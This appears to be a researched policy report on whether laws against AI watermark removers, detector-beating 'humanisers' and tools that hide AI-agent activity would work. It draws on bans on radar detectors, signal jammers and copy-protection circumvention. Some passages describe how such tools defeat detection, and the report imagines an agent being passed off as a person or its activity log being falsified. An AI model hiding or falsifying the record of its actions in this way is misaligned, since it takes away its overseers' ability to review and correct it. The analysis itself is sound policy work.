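# Regulating tools that evade AI watermarks, AI-text detectors and AI-agent monitoring

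## What are AI evasion tools, and how can a law forbid them?

An evasion tool is a device or program whose main use is to defeat a system of monitoring, detection or marking. Radar detectors, for example, warn drivers of police speed checks. AI evasion tools work against systems that reveal AI's involvement in something. Some remove the marks that AI companies place in generated text and pictures, some get AI-written prose past detection software, and others could hide or falsify the record of what an AI program has done.

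Governments have banned other evasion tools, such as radar detectors, signal jammers, software that breaks copy protection, hacking tools, devices that cheat emissions tests, and essay mills, which write students' coursework for pay. AI evasion tools are too new to have much of a track record, so these older bans are the closest thing to evidence on whether a new ban would help.

### The systems and the tools that defeat them

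An AI watermark is a pattern placed in AI-generated content that a matching detector can find. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, explains that the pattern in text from Claude, its language model, lies in choices between equally good words, and that only someone with the right key can find it. The key holder learns that Claude was probably involved in writing the text, but nothing about the user. Anthropic attaches provenance metadata to image files. This metadata is a record of origin that travels with a file, often with a cryptographic signature. Anthropic's follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. A watermark remover is a tool that strips AI watermarks, visible labels or provenance metadata. *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* (2026), by the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, recounts that a developer, Guillaume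 Meyer, released one for Claude's text in the summer of 2026. Meyer objects to the way Anthropic marks text and denies wanting to help fraudsters.

If an essay has no watermark, or a teacher lacks the key to check for one, the teacher can use an AI-text detector, which estimates from style and statistics whether a text is AI-written. The Broward school district in Florida, which has more than 230,000 pupils, uses a Turnitin detector that estimates what percentage of an essay was written by AI. Turnitin warns that scores of 20% or lower are less reliable and that schools should not punish anyone based on the score alone, according to Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025).

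A detector's false-positive rate is the share of innocent items it wrongly flags. Its false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that pass as human. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) point out that a school has to trade the risk of false accusations against the chance of catching AI text. They treat a false-positive rate of 0.5% as a stringent limit. If every pupil in Broward handed in one essay written without AI, a detector at that limit would wrongly flag about 1,150 essays.

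A humaniser is software that rewrites AI-written text so that detectors classify it as human writing. *Dramaturgies Of Deception*, by Roe, Perkins and colleagues, describes these services as part of a cycle in which universities monitor students more closely and students buy technology to evade the monitoring. The customers include honest students as well as those handing in a chatbot's essay. *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes honest students who pay $10 to $20 a month for tools that scan and rewrite their work, because detectors sometimes flag what they wrote themselves.

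An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, for instance by browsing websites and filling in forms. Agent monitoring means identifying such a program and recording and reviewing what it does. For example, a firm that lets an agent answer customers' email may keep a log of every message and have an employee read a sample. A tool for evading this monitoring would pass the agent off as a person or tamper with the log. Students can already buy a similar tool, the autotyper, which types a finished text into a document at human speed, with fake typos and deletions. Autotypers fake the document's version history, which teachers had begun to check for large blocks of pasted text.

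### Forbidding the act and forbidding the tool

A use ban prohibits evading a system oneself, as a student does by disguising a chatbot's essay. A supply ban prohibits making, selling, advertising or sharing an evasion tool, so it applies to the company that runs the humaniser the student used. A legislature can enact either or both.

Use bans are fair in that they penalise only the person who does wrong and leave the tool available to everyone else. But they are hard to enforce, as copyright owners learned from private copying. Zimmerman (2012), in *Daddy Are We There Yet*, observes that such copying often happens out of public view, so finding it takes something close to "spying". Lawsuits against individuals are expensive, and it is hard to gauge how long a few of them deter other people. Justice Clarence Thomas took a similar view in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc.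 v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), writing that pursuing each infringer "does little to stem the tide". Even tracing an infringement to an internet address may not identify the person responsible, because a whole household, coffee shop or dormitory can share one address. With AI evasion, there may also be no sign that anyone broke the rule, because a humaniser that works produces an essay with nothing visibly wrong with it.

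Suppliers of evasion tools are easier to pursue than users because there are fewer of them and they have to advertise. In *MGM v. Grokster*, a 2005 case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court reasoned that when there are too many infringers to pursue, the "only practical alternative" may be to go after the distributor. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the 2001 Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention) gives another reason. People who want to break into computers need tools, and their demand can create a black market, so the criminal law should act "at the source", before the break-in. The drawback is that legislators have to judge a tool before anyone has misused it, and their decision affects all its users, including honest ones. Software suppliers can also move abroad, or give the program away so that copies remain available after the company is gone.

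### Where a law can attach

A law can place its duty on any of several parties, most directly the evader. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 bills and laws on labelling AI content from 2022 to the start of 2025, all but one of them American. Twenty-six require people to disclose that they used AI, and seven forbid anyone to remove a disclosure. The researchers warn that duties on users greatly increase the number of people a regulator has to watch and leave unclear how violations would be detected.

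The company that makes an evasion tool often sells it too. The Budapest Convention covers production, sale, import and distribution, as well as compiling hyperlinks that help people reach a tool. A ban on advertising could cover promoters. The Star describes a video in which an influencer with 6.5 million TikTok followers demonstrates Grubby AI, an app that humanises and autotypes.

A host or app store may know little about what a tool is for, yet it can cut off thousands of customers at once. American courts are reluctant to hold such intermediaries responsible without a clear statute. In the Cox case, record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were infringing copyright. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that knowledge alone is not enough and that a provider is liable only if it induced the infringement or offered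 a service tailored to it. The ruling concerns only copyright, but the Court added that Congress ordinarily says so expressly when it wants to hold one party liable for another's wrong. A legislature that wanted app stores to remove humanisers would be wise to state that duty in the statute.

The last party a law could regulate is the provider of the evaded system. Fourteen of the 43 documents require AI providers to mark their output, and a law can also require the mark to be hard to remove. Edwards notes that the EU's AI Act puts its marking duty on providers and does not cover a developer like Meyer. Providers can also set their own rules by contract. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures", and Edwards thinks the phrase could be read to cover watermark removal, with account suspension as one possible penalty.

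### Primary purpose, intent and dual use

Many programs remove or destroy marks without anyone intending it. A photo editor that drops metadata when it saves a picture also discards the record of the picture's origin, and the user may never know. Edwards points out that every text editor strips metadata, and uses this function to prepare Word documents for posting online. Fábrega and colleagues note that everyday operations such as image compression and the automatic tidying of spaces can also destroy a watermark. Such programs are "dual use", meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. A supply ban that ignored this would outlaw much of the software on an ordinary computer.

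The common remedy is a primary-purpose test, which covers a tool only if it is mainly designed, useful or marketed for evasion. The Council of Europe records that the drafters of the Budapest Convention debated their version at length. They considered covering only tools that had no purpose but crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove such a case. They also considered covering every device, lawful or not, but then only the accused person's intent would have made a sale criminal. They compromised by covering devices "designed, or adapted, primarily" for an offence and requiring that the supplier intend the tool to be used for a crime. They also exempted tools for authorised security testing. This exemption is a simple safe harbour, a legal guarantee that the state will not punish a specified activity, such as good-faith research.

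American copyright law is more lenient towards toolmakers. In 1984 the Supreme Court declined to hold Sony liable for selling the Betamax video recorder, which buyers could use to copy programmes unlawfully, because it was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" such as recording a show to watch later. That rule protects a tool with one substantial lawful use even if its unlawful use is larger, but a primary-purpose test might not.

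The maker of a product with lawful uses can still lose this protection through its business conduct. The companies in the Grokster case distributed software that could share any kind of file. They courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright holders had sued, and made no attempt to filter out infringing files. Their advertising income also grew with use of the software, which was mostly infringing. The Court concluded from these facts together that the companies had an unlawful aim, and the software's lawful uses did not protect them.

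A legal test for humanisers would have to rely heavily on how they are marketed. According to Turnitin's *What are AI bypassers*, many began as readability aids, and some later started to advertise their ability to beat detectors. The same program could therefore count as an evasion tool or not, depending on its advertisements. Grammarly is even harder to classify. It has been a writing aid for 17 years, and it now offers a humaniser, a scan for phrases that might set off a detector, and a tool professors can use to screen for AI misconduct. The product as a whole is a writing aid, but its humaniser might count as an evasion tool if judged separately. George Cusack, who directs AI academic initiatives at Carleton College, told the New York Times that apps sold openly for cheating trouble him less than those marketed as "help". A test that relies on marketing would reverse those priorities,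 because it would catch the openly sold apps first.

### How to judge whether a ban works

Enforceability is how much a ban reduces the supply and use of a tool in practice. The best evidence is a comparison of use before and after the ban, based on surveys, sales or inspections, preferably alongside figures from somewhere without a ban, since use can change for other reasons. Prosecutions and penalties are weaker evidence, and the fines that officials collect matter more than the maximum fine the law allows. Of the 43 documents that Fábrega and colleagues studied, 22 mention no penalty, so many proposals would not produce even this weaker evidence.

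Prosecution counts are easy to misread. A ban may lead to few cases because it frightened people into obeying it or because officials ignored it. Private enforcement figures can be ambiguous in the same way, as the Cox dispute shows. Over roughly two years, a monitoring firm sent Cox 163,148 notices of apparent infringement, and Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement. The record companies saw this as neglect, noting that Cox had cut off hundreds of thousands of customers for not paying their bills. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified, which would mean that few customers needed to be cut off. The U.S. Supreme Court described both accounts but did not have to choose between them.

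An independent measure of use is needed to tell whether a ban is deterring people or being neglected. When there are few cases, a steep fall in use suggests that the ban deters, while steady use suggests that nobody is enforcing it or that the offence is too hard to prove, as the Budapest drafters feared theirs might be. Some suppliers also give up before any official acts, which a count of prosecutions would miss. After the New York Times contacted the registered owner of Typeflo, an autotyper, the app and its social media accounts disappeared.

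A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity for fear that a rule might cover it. Good evidence of one is a specific case, such as a researcher who withdrew a paper or a developer who took a program offline and can explain why. Work that never reached publication is harder to document, so the evidence has to come from surveys and personal testimony, often from people with a stake in the outcome. Fábrega and colleagues expect bans on removing AI disclosures to have a chilling effect, because researchers cannot find out how robust a watermark is without studying how to remove it. Of the seven documents with such a ban, only an Ohio bill limited it to removal meant to conceal that AI had made the content. The warning is plausible, but it is a prediction based on the wording of bills, which is weaker evidence than one documented withdrawal.

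In an arms race, each improvement in detection prompts one in evasion, and vice versa. A ban helps the detecting side only if it slows the makers of evasion tools more than it slows the researchers who look for weaknesses in detectors. Evidence of an arms race would be dated measures and countermeasures, with some test of how well each one worked. According to Tech & Learning's *AI Humanizers*, Turnitin announced in late August 2025 that it had updated its detector to flag humanised text. Turnitin sells detection, so its claim needs independent checks. The Tech & Learning writer tried a few humanisers and was unimpressed. One left a score of 100% AI unchanged, and another lowered it to 66%. In a much larger test, Jabarian and Imas found that the commercial detector Pangram held up against humanisers, while the other three detectors' performance varied from case to case.

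## What happened when radar detectors and signal jammers were banned?

A radar detector is a radio receiver that sounds an alarm when it picks up the beam of a police radar gun. A jammer is a transmitter that stops equipment from working by flooding the frequency it uses with noise. Some jammers block radar guns, and others block mobile phones or GPS, the satellite positioning system used by vehicle trackers. American lawmakers have restricted these devices since the 1960s. Nearly every state lets car drivers use detectors, but federal law forbids almost everyone to sell or use a radio jammer.

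### Receivers, transmitters and the law

A radar gun sends out a radio beam and works out a car's speed from the change in frequency of the echo. The beam spreads as it travels, so the power that reaches a car at distance R is proportional to 1/R². The echo also spreads on its way back, so the power that returns to the gun is proportional to 1/R⁴. Doubling the distance cuts the power at the car to a quarter and the power returning to the gun to a sixteenth. Because a detector needs only the outgoing beam and the gun needs the much weaker echo, a detector can warn the driver while the car is still too far away for the gun to measure its speed.

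Virginia's law against radar detectors dates from 1962. One of the first commercial models, the Radar Sentry, had gone on sale a year earlier for just under $40, according to Best Car Audio's *How Radar Detectors Have Changed Over the Years*. The current text, in the Code of Virginia's *Radar detectors; demerit points not to be awarded*, bans both use and supply. Nobody may drive with a detector, use one on the road or sell one in the state. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the device was on or working, because its presence in the vehicle counts as evidence of the offence. A driver has a defence if the device had no power source and was out of everyone's reach. The consequences are mild, since drivers get no demerit points and officers must return any detector they take as evidence.

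The District of Columbia has a similar ban. Connecticut also had one in 1990, but by December 1993 the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Detectors in Trucks, Buses Banned Under New Federal Rule* listed bans only in Virginia and the District. The article reported that a new federal rule would ban detectors from January 1994 in interstate trucks and buses that weigh more than 10,000 pounds or carry 16 or more passengers. The rule left penalties to the states and did not penalise states that failed to enforce it. It was still in force in July 2026, according to J. J. Keller's *Radar detectors* (2026), a guide for trucking firms. The rule's text, reprinted in the Georgia Department of Public Safety's *Attention Commercial Vehicle Drivers with Radar Detectors*, applies to drivers and their employers. It places no duty on makers or sellers of detectors, so a shop can lawfully sell one to a trucker.

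Federal law restricts signal jammers much more than radar detectors. Under section 302a of title 47 of the U.S. Code, nobody may make, import, sell, advertise for sale, ship or use a radio device that breaks the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the FCC approves no jammers for sale to the public. Section 333 also forbids wilful interference with licensed or authorised radio communications. Neither provision covers radar detectors, because they are built to receive signals.

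The FCC regulates only radio, so its powers don't cover laser jammers, which interfere with police speed guns that use light. Some states have therefore banned laser jammers themselves. Automoblog's *Are Radar Detectors Legal* lists California, Illinois, Texas and Utah among them, and Virginia's statute covers any device that purposefully interferes with a laser measurement. In other states a driver may be free to use a laser jammer, although jamming a radar gun would still break federal law.

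### Did drivers give up their detectors?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, made several roadside counts of detector use before the federal truck rule. For *Radar detector use in trucks in 17 states* (Teed and Williams, 1990), the institute's observers drove a passenger van below the truck speed limit, with a receiver that could sense working detectors and a speed radar that detectors could not pick up. At least 52% of all trucks were using a detector. The figure for tractor-semitrailers was at least 59%, ranging from 39% in California to 69% in Oklahoma. A 1992 institute study cited by the Los Angeles Times found detectors in 40% of tractor-trailers in seven eastern states but in only 4% of passenger cars.

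These counts give a good baseline for the truck ban, but the evidence from after January 1994 is mostly anecdotal. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Texas Enforcing Radar Detector Regulations* (2002) reports that, eight years into the ban, Texas had bought 101 devices for finding detectors, partly with federal money, and might buy 43 more by the summer. One independent trucker said he would take his chances and treat any fines as a cost of doing business. Georgia's notice to truckers states that many commercial drivers use detectors illegally. A good number of drivers plainly went on using detectors, but use among truckers may still have fallen a long way from 52%, since a state would want to catch the remaining users even if they were few.

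A later count with the same method could also have been misleading. The observers could find only radar detectors that leaked a signal on the frequencies their receiver covered, and manufacturers were learning to move that signal to other frequencies. A lower count might have meant that fewer detectors were in use or that they were harder to find. Measuring humaniser use by running essays through an AI-text detector would have the same problem, because the count would miss the humanisers that work best.

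Virginia had banned detectors in all vehicles for 28 years before its police first got a device for finding them, in the summer of 1990. The Roanoke Times' *Police Device Detects Radar Detectors* (1990) describes a trooper trying one out beside Interstate 95, north of Richmond. It picked up a detector at least once a minute for 20 minutes. Many of those drivers may have been passing through from states where detectors were legal, so the test is weak evidence of how many Virginians used them. The insurance institute estimated at the time that at least one in eight motorists in Maryland and Virginia was using a detector. Because that estimate combines Virginia with Maryland, which had no ban, it cannot show how much Virginia's ban achieved.

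The same report suggests why the ban was weak. A state police spokesman said that Virginians bought their detectors by mail order or drove across the state line. A ban on sales in one state does little when every neighbouring state allows them. The state kept no statistics on confiscated detectors, and often the only penalty was a speeding ticket, which gave drivers little reason to obey the ban on use. Ontario's police were stricter. They had used devices that find radar detectors since 1988 and had seized and destroyed hundreds of detectors.

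The truck rule improves on Virginia's law by forbidding trucking companies to require or permit drivers to use a detector, which gives companies a reason to check their own cabs. The industry split between companies and independent truckers, according to Deseret News' *Radar detector ban effective Jan. 19* (1993). The American Trucking Association, which represented 40,000 companies, welcomed the rule and suggested that its lobbying had brought it about. An association of independent truckers called the rule a waste of effort. Independent truckers often own the vehicles they drive, so nobody except the police is likely to inspect those trucks.

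The two groups also disagreed about whether detectors have any honest use. The American Trucking Association's spokesman said that the only reason to have one is to break the law. The independents' spokesman replied that no legitimate data linked detectors to accidents. Teed and Williams found that trucks with detectors were more likely to be speeding. *Radar detector use and speeds in Maryland and Virginia* (1990), by Freedman, Williams and colleagues, found the same for all categories of vehicle at four interstate sites. Neither study can show that detectors make people speed, because drivers who already mean to speed have the most reason to buy one.

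Virginia's legislators had a similar debate in 2010, when a bill to repeal the ban reached the House of Delegates. Joe May, who supported the bill, argued that the ban hurt tourism and business, according to The Washington Times (2010). A driver going from Maine to Florida had to worry about having a detector only in Virginia. May also claimed that detectors make roads safer because drivers slow down when the alarm sounds. Delegate Charles Carrico, a former state trooper, said that in his experience detectors make roads more dangerous. The bill failed narrowly, then by a larger margin when the House voted again, according to the lawyer Andrew Flusche's *Virginia Radar Detector Ban Still In Force*.

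Bans on radar detectors seem to have deterred little lawful activity. In Virginia, travellers can legally carry a detector if it is unplugged and locked in the boot, and the statute exempts radio receivers used lawfully to pick up licensed signals. Most complaints are about inconvenience or the freedom to be warned of a speed trap. Nobody in these debates described researchers or manufacturers abandoning lawful work, which is the kind of loss that matters most for software.

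### The arms race on the road

Police in Connecticut began using a radar speed meter in the late 1940s, and detectors reached the market in the 1960s. Palmer's *Gotcha* (2025) dates the start of the real contest between police and drivers to 1974, when the federal government set a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Drivers bought millions of detectors over that decade. Many chose the Fuzzbuster, which Dale Smith invented in 1968, partly because he had been caught in a speed trap. Its successor, the Escort, came from a company founded in 1976. The Escort had twice the Fuzzbuster's range on the older police frequency band, according to The Truth About Cars' *The Insider's Guide to Speed Enforcement Pt. 2* (2008), and also covered a newer band that police guns had begun to use.

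Police countered radar detectors with "instant-on" radar. An officer keeps the gun's transmitter off until a car is close, then switches it on for a moment. With no beam to detect while the car is far away, the driver gets an early warning only if the officer happens to check another car further up the road. The Truth About Cars compares the older, continuous beam to headlights on a dark highway, and instant-on radar to a child's torch flicking on and off in daylight. Manufacturers responded with detectors that could scan the police bands quickly enough to catch such short signals.

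Officials also tried using the detectors to slow drivers down. *Evaluation of Unmanned Radar Installations* (Pigman, Agent and colleagues, 1987) describes an experiment on Interstate 75 in northern Kentucky, where the state put up several radar transmitters, with no officers present, to set off the detectors in passing cars. This countermeasure didn't require a ban, and it worked only on drivers who had bought a detector.

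In 1990, Virginia's troopers received a radar-detector detector, which picked up radio signals leaking from radar detectors. The signals came from the detector's oscillator, a circuit that generates a radio signal for tuning, and the police device could pick them up from as far as 1,600 feet away. Manufacturers then began to use oscillators at higher frequencies. The FCC's *First Report and Order* (2002) states that they did so both to pick up police radar better and to make detectors harder for police to find. Police receivers covered only certain bands and could not pick up an oscillator outside them.

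Some of the new oscillators leaked signals into the band that small satellite dishes use for reception. This interfered with credit card checks at shops and petrol stations, whose dishes stood close to the ground and to passing cars. The FCC tested several detectors and measured signals of 33,000 to 231,000 microvolts per metre at a distance of three metres. It then set a limit of 500, which the tested detectors had exceeded by a factor of 66 to 462. It also required every detector to be certified before sale.

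The FCC acted to protect the satellite dishes and did nothing to help police find detectors. Its limit covers only the satellite band, and it expected manufacturers to comply by changing their oscillators' frequency. The manufacturers' trade group had already planned that change for 2003. From 2002, one federal agency certified detectors for sale while another banned truckers from carrying them. An undated column in Heavy Duty Trucking describes a product that took advantage of this. Its maker called it "critical for over-the-road drivers" and completely undetectable by police devices, although the federal ban covered most of those drivers.

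Laser guns reached police forces around 1990. Radar detectors cannot pick up light, so manufacturers added optical sensors. But a laser beam is so narrow that it covers little more than one car, so the officer usually has a reading by the time the sensor responds. Some manufacturers therefore turned to jammers, which stop a laser gun from displaying a speed. Makers of laser guns then added a warning that alerts the officer to some jammers but not all. Dees (1995), in *New Kind of Traffic Jam*, notes that officers who use radar must be able to estimate a car's speed by eye to within 5 to 10 miles per hour, and that some veteran officers used their estimates to defeat radar jammers.

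The bans on radar detectors seem to have done little to help police defeat them. Instant-on radar and laser guns reduced detectors' usefulness the most, and police would have wanted both even where detectors were legal. The only countermeasure that depended on a ban was the radar-detector detector, and manufacturers found a way around it within about a decade. They could afford to because they could still legally sell to car drivers in almost every state. A nationwide ban might have cut off the revenue that funded new models, but nobody in the United States has tried one.

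### Finding jammers and fining their sellers

The jammer ban covers the whole country and forbids both use and supply. Investigators have had some success in catching users, because a jammer has to transmit and they can trace a transmission. Wireless Estimator's *Company offering cell, drone and other jammers is fined $35 million* describes how they caught a commuter in Florida who wanted to stop other drivers from talking on the phone. In April 2013 a phone company reported that its masts near Tampa had interference during the morning and evening rush hours. FCC agents watched the route and used direction-finding equipment to trace the signal to the commuter's car. Sheriff's deputies stopped the car, and their own radios cut out as they approached it. The FCC fined the driver $48,000, the maximum of $16,000 for each of three violations.

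The commuter had been jamming phones for about two years by then, on the same road at the same times of day. A jammer used occasionally and in different places would be much harder to trace. A case at Newark airport in New Jersey also took a long time to solve. A GPS jammer in a passing vehicle had been disrupting an aircraft landing system, and in 2012 investigators traced it to a man who used it to hide his company truck from his employer's tracking system. The FCC proposed a fine of almost $32,000. The driver had no interest in aircraft. He wanted to escape supervision at work, which is the same motive as that of someone who hides an AI agent's activity from a monitor.

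In both cases the authorities got involved because the jammer stopped somebody else's equipment from working. Humanisers and watermark removers don't do that. The cases also don't show how many jammers are on the roads, because the FCC may never notice a driver whose jammer affects only the tracker in one van.

Sellers of jammers advertise openly, which makes them easy to find, but many are abroad. The FCC's largest case concerned C.T.S. Technology, a Chinese electronics company that sold jammers online. Kelley Drye's *FCC Proposes Record $34 Million Fine for Marketing Illegal Signal Jammers* describes how FCC staff posed as American customers under aliases and bought ten devices. The FCC then counted each of the 285 models on offer as a separate violation. In June 2014 it proposed the maximum fine of $122,500 per model, or $34,912,500 in total. It also ordered the company to stop selling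 to Americans and to name everyone in the United States who had bought a jammer.

CommLawBlog, a blog by communications lawyers, supported the FCC's aim but doubted its legal basis for penalising C.T.S. The company had acted in China, where shipping a jammer to an American address might be legal. The clearest breach of American law was importing the ten devices, which FCC staff had done themselves by ordering them. The lawyers thought the case for penalising the other 275 models was even weaker, because a company cannot easily limit online advertising to certain countries. They also expected C.T.S. not to pay. The FCC would then have to sue in an American court, whose jurisdiction might not extend to China.

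C.T.S. had not paid its fine by 2024, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) in an unrelated case. The FCC's forfeiture order of May 2016, which ChrisSmolinski copied onto a radio hobbyists' forum in *$35 million dollar fine for selling cell phone jammers*, describes the attempt to serve the company. An international treaty required the FCC to ask China's Ministry of Justice to deliver the papers. The ministry received them in March 2015, but FCC staff contacted it four times over the following year and never got confirmation that C.T.S. had been served. The FCC eventually entered a default judgment for the full amount.

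C.T.S. changed its behaviour, at least in public. In its announcement of the fine (2016), the FCC acknowledged that the company had taken steps that appeared to bring its marketing into line with American law. On one of its websites, the company now said it would sell jammers only to authorised government agencies, and claimed that its ordering system rejected American addresses. It made these changes before the fine became final, while it was ignoring the FCC's letters, so the publicity or the fear of losing other American business may have mattered more than the penalty. The evidence is thin, however, because the FCC relied on the company's own website, and the fine concerned sales through a different site, Aiswa.com.

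Geoffrey Starks, an FCC commissioner, complained in 2021 that this case and another against a Chinese company had "gone nowhere". The FCC then adopted a rule, in force since February 2023, requiring anyone who applies for approval of a radio device to name a US agent who can receive legal papers. The rule helps with foreign companies that want to sell lawful products, but it does little about companies that sell only jammers, which have no reason to apply because the FCC would never approve a jammer. It doesn't always work on applicants either. In November 2024 the FCC proposed a fine of $734,872 against Eken, a Hong Kong maker of video doorbells, which had apparently given a wrong address for its US agent and then ignored the FCC's questions.

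The jammer ban is therefore easier to enforce against a persistent user in Florida than against a seller in Shenzhen, even though the seller is easier to find. Officials can enforce a supply ban only if the seller, or a company the seller depends on, is within reach of the law. This is harder with software because an American buyer can download a watermark remover, whereas a jammer has to pass through customs.

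### Who has a good reason to use a jammer?

The jammer ban has little chilling effect because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to own a jammer. The 2016 order states that jammers have "no lawful consumer use", and the statute's narrow exception allows companies to sell them to the federal government for authorised official use. This makes the ban simple, because prosecutors do not have to prove what a device is primarily for, but few AI evasion tools would be so easy to classify.

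Even so, state and local prisons have pressed for years to be allowed to jam the phones that inmates smuggle in. Federal prisons are already allowed to do this, according to an FCC statement in favour of the change. Prison Phone Justice's *FCC Issues Proposed Rule Permitting Cellphone Jammers in Prisons and Jails* cites a figure of nearly 500,000 smuggled phones, from a security company that sells equipment for stopping them, and contrasts it with a count by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, of 20,000 phones that 20 state prison systems seized in a year. The true number probably lies somewhere in between, because a count of seizures leaves out the phones that guards never find, and the company has a reason to exaggerate.

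On September 30, 2025, the FCC (2025) proposed to let state and local prisons jam contraband phones, provided that lawful users nearby did not suffer interference. Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids interference with authorised communications, and the FCC cannot repeal a statute. According to Filter's *FCC Moves Forward With Prison Cell Phone Signal-Jamming*, the FCC would instead withdraw authorisation from contraband phones inside a prison, so that jamming them would no longer interfere with anything the statute protects. Commissioner Anna Gomez (2025) supported the goal but worried about the method. Her statement in *Promoting Technological Solutions to Combat Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* points out that the Act forbids any person to interfere with authorised signals, and that the FCC has applied this to jamming for about 90 years.

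The mobile phone companies AT&T and Verizon and their trade group also objected, arguing that the FCC lacked the power to give state prisons this option. The dispute was still unresolved in May 2026, when two Republican lawmakers wrote to the FCC's chairman to urge quick action, according to the Office of Rep. David Kustoff's *Sen. Cotton, Rep. Kustoff Pressure FCC's Carr to Allow Mobile Phone Jamming* (2026). One of them, Senator Tom Cotton, had been introducing bills to allow prison jamming since 2019. The federal exception has no procedure for adding another user, so state prisons must wait for Congress to amend the law or for the FCC to find a way around it that the courts will accept.

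## Did bans on copy-protection circumvention tools work, and whom did they deter?

Section 1201 of title 17 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), forbids people to break the digital locks on films, books and software, and forbids anyone to supply tools for doing so. Every three years, officials decide who is exempt from the ban on breaking locks. Because most of the tools are software, the ban on supplying them is a closer precedent for AI evasion tools than the bans on radar detectors and jammers. It has driven several commercial products off the market, but free software that does the same job is still easy to download. It has also deterred researchers who wanted to show that a lock was weak.

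### What section 1201 forbids

Congress passed the ban to carry out the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996, which requires members to provide effective remedies against people who circumvent the technology that protects authors' works. The treaty does not mention circumvention tools, but Congress banned them too.

The statute, published in full in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, distinguishes two kinds of lock. An access control, such as the encryption on a film DVD, keeps people from opening a work without permission. A copy control limits what people can do with a work once they have opened it, such as duplicating it. The use ban covers only access controls, which nobody may decrypt, bypass, remove or disable without the copyright owner's authority. There are two supply bans, one for tools that defeat access controls and one for tools that defeat copy controls.

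Section 1201 therefore bans selling a program that breaks copy controls, but not breaking the controls oneself. According to a legal treatise, *§ 3.02 Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, Congress left out a ban on the act itself to preserve fair use, the right to use a work without permission for purposes such as criticism or teaching.

Both supply bans use the same three tests, and a tool is illegal if it meets any one of them:

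- Its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention.
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" other than circumvention.
- The supplier, or someone working with the supplier, knowingly markets it for circumvention.

Under the third test, advertising alone can make a program illegal, and the first test is stricter than the rule that protected Sony's video recorder. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) explains that most courts do not accept fair use as a defence and that courts have protected even locks many security researchers would call ineffective. Prosecutors must prove that a violation was wilful and for financial gain, but a company suing for damages does not have to.

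The EU's counterpart is Article 6 of its 2001 copyright directive, which has much the same three tests for tools. Its ban on circumvention itself is broader because it also covers copy controls, but it applies only to people who know, or should know, that they are circumventing a control. The directive requires member states to make sure that rights holders give people a way to benefit from certain copyright exceptions, rather than providing for new exemptions every three years.

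### Companies stopped selling, but the code stayed online

Bans on supplying circumvention tools have worked best against companies that sold them openly. 321 Studios, a Missouri company, sold software for copying DVDs and promoted it for backing up discs that customers owned. In February 2004 a federal judge in California ruled that the software was illegal regardless of how customers used it, and ordered the company to stop selling it. 321 Studios closed that August. In 2008 RealNetworks launched RealDVD, a more cautious design that kept copied films encrypted and playable only on a few of the buyer's own computers. A judge halted sales within days. RealNetworks settled in 2010, agreeing to abandon the product and pay $4.5 million towards the other side's legal costs.

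Both companies had staff and assets in the United States, so a court order was enough to stop them. Free code has been much harder to suppress. DeCSS, a DVD-decrypting program that the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen helped create, appeared online in 1999. In 2000 the film studios won an order that barred the hacker magazine 2600 from posting the program or linking to copies. An appeal court upheld the order in 2001, although it accepted that computer code is a form of speech. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen. Other websites kept offering DeCSS, and free video players that can decrypt DVDs are still available.

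In 2007 someone published a 32-character key for decrypting HD DVDs, a short-lived successor to the DVD. The organisation that licensed the encryption sent takedown notices, and the news site Digg began deleting posts that contained the key. Users reposted it so often that Digg stopped deleting the posts the same day. The licensing body changed the key on later discs, but the replacement appeared online at about the time those discs went on sale.

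In October 2020, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, asked GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, to remove youtube-dl. This free program downloads videos from YouTube and many other sites. The RIAA argued that it circumvented YouTube's protection, and noted that its code used copyrighted songs as test cases. GitHub removed the program but restored it in November, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that youtube-dl reads a YouTube page the same way a web browser does. GitHub also promised that technical and legal experts would review such claims in future, and set aside $1 million to help developers defend themselves.

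GitHub still applies some of that scrutiny. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent takedown requests over AI-assisted copies of software. GitHub found too little information to support the circumvention claims, though it acted on other copyright claims in the same disputes.

An intermediary that complies with a notice can badly hurt a supplier without any court ruling. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) recounts that RIAA notices in 2019 made Yout, a site for saving audio from YouTube, very hard to find through Google. Yout's operator said its advertising income suffered, according to Van der Sar's *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (2025). Yout sued the RIAA, lost in 2022 and appealed.

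It is hard to tell whether these cases reduced film copying, because DVD copying would have declined anyway as streaming replaced discs.

Rights holders have made little use of the use ban. Weinberg (2026), in *Unbalanced Interests*, found only 12 suits filed between October 2021 and October 2024 that had a meaningful connection to the ban. One maker of design software brought five of them. All 12 also included ordinary copyright claims, so the plaintiffs could have sued without it.

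### The researchers who broke a watermark

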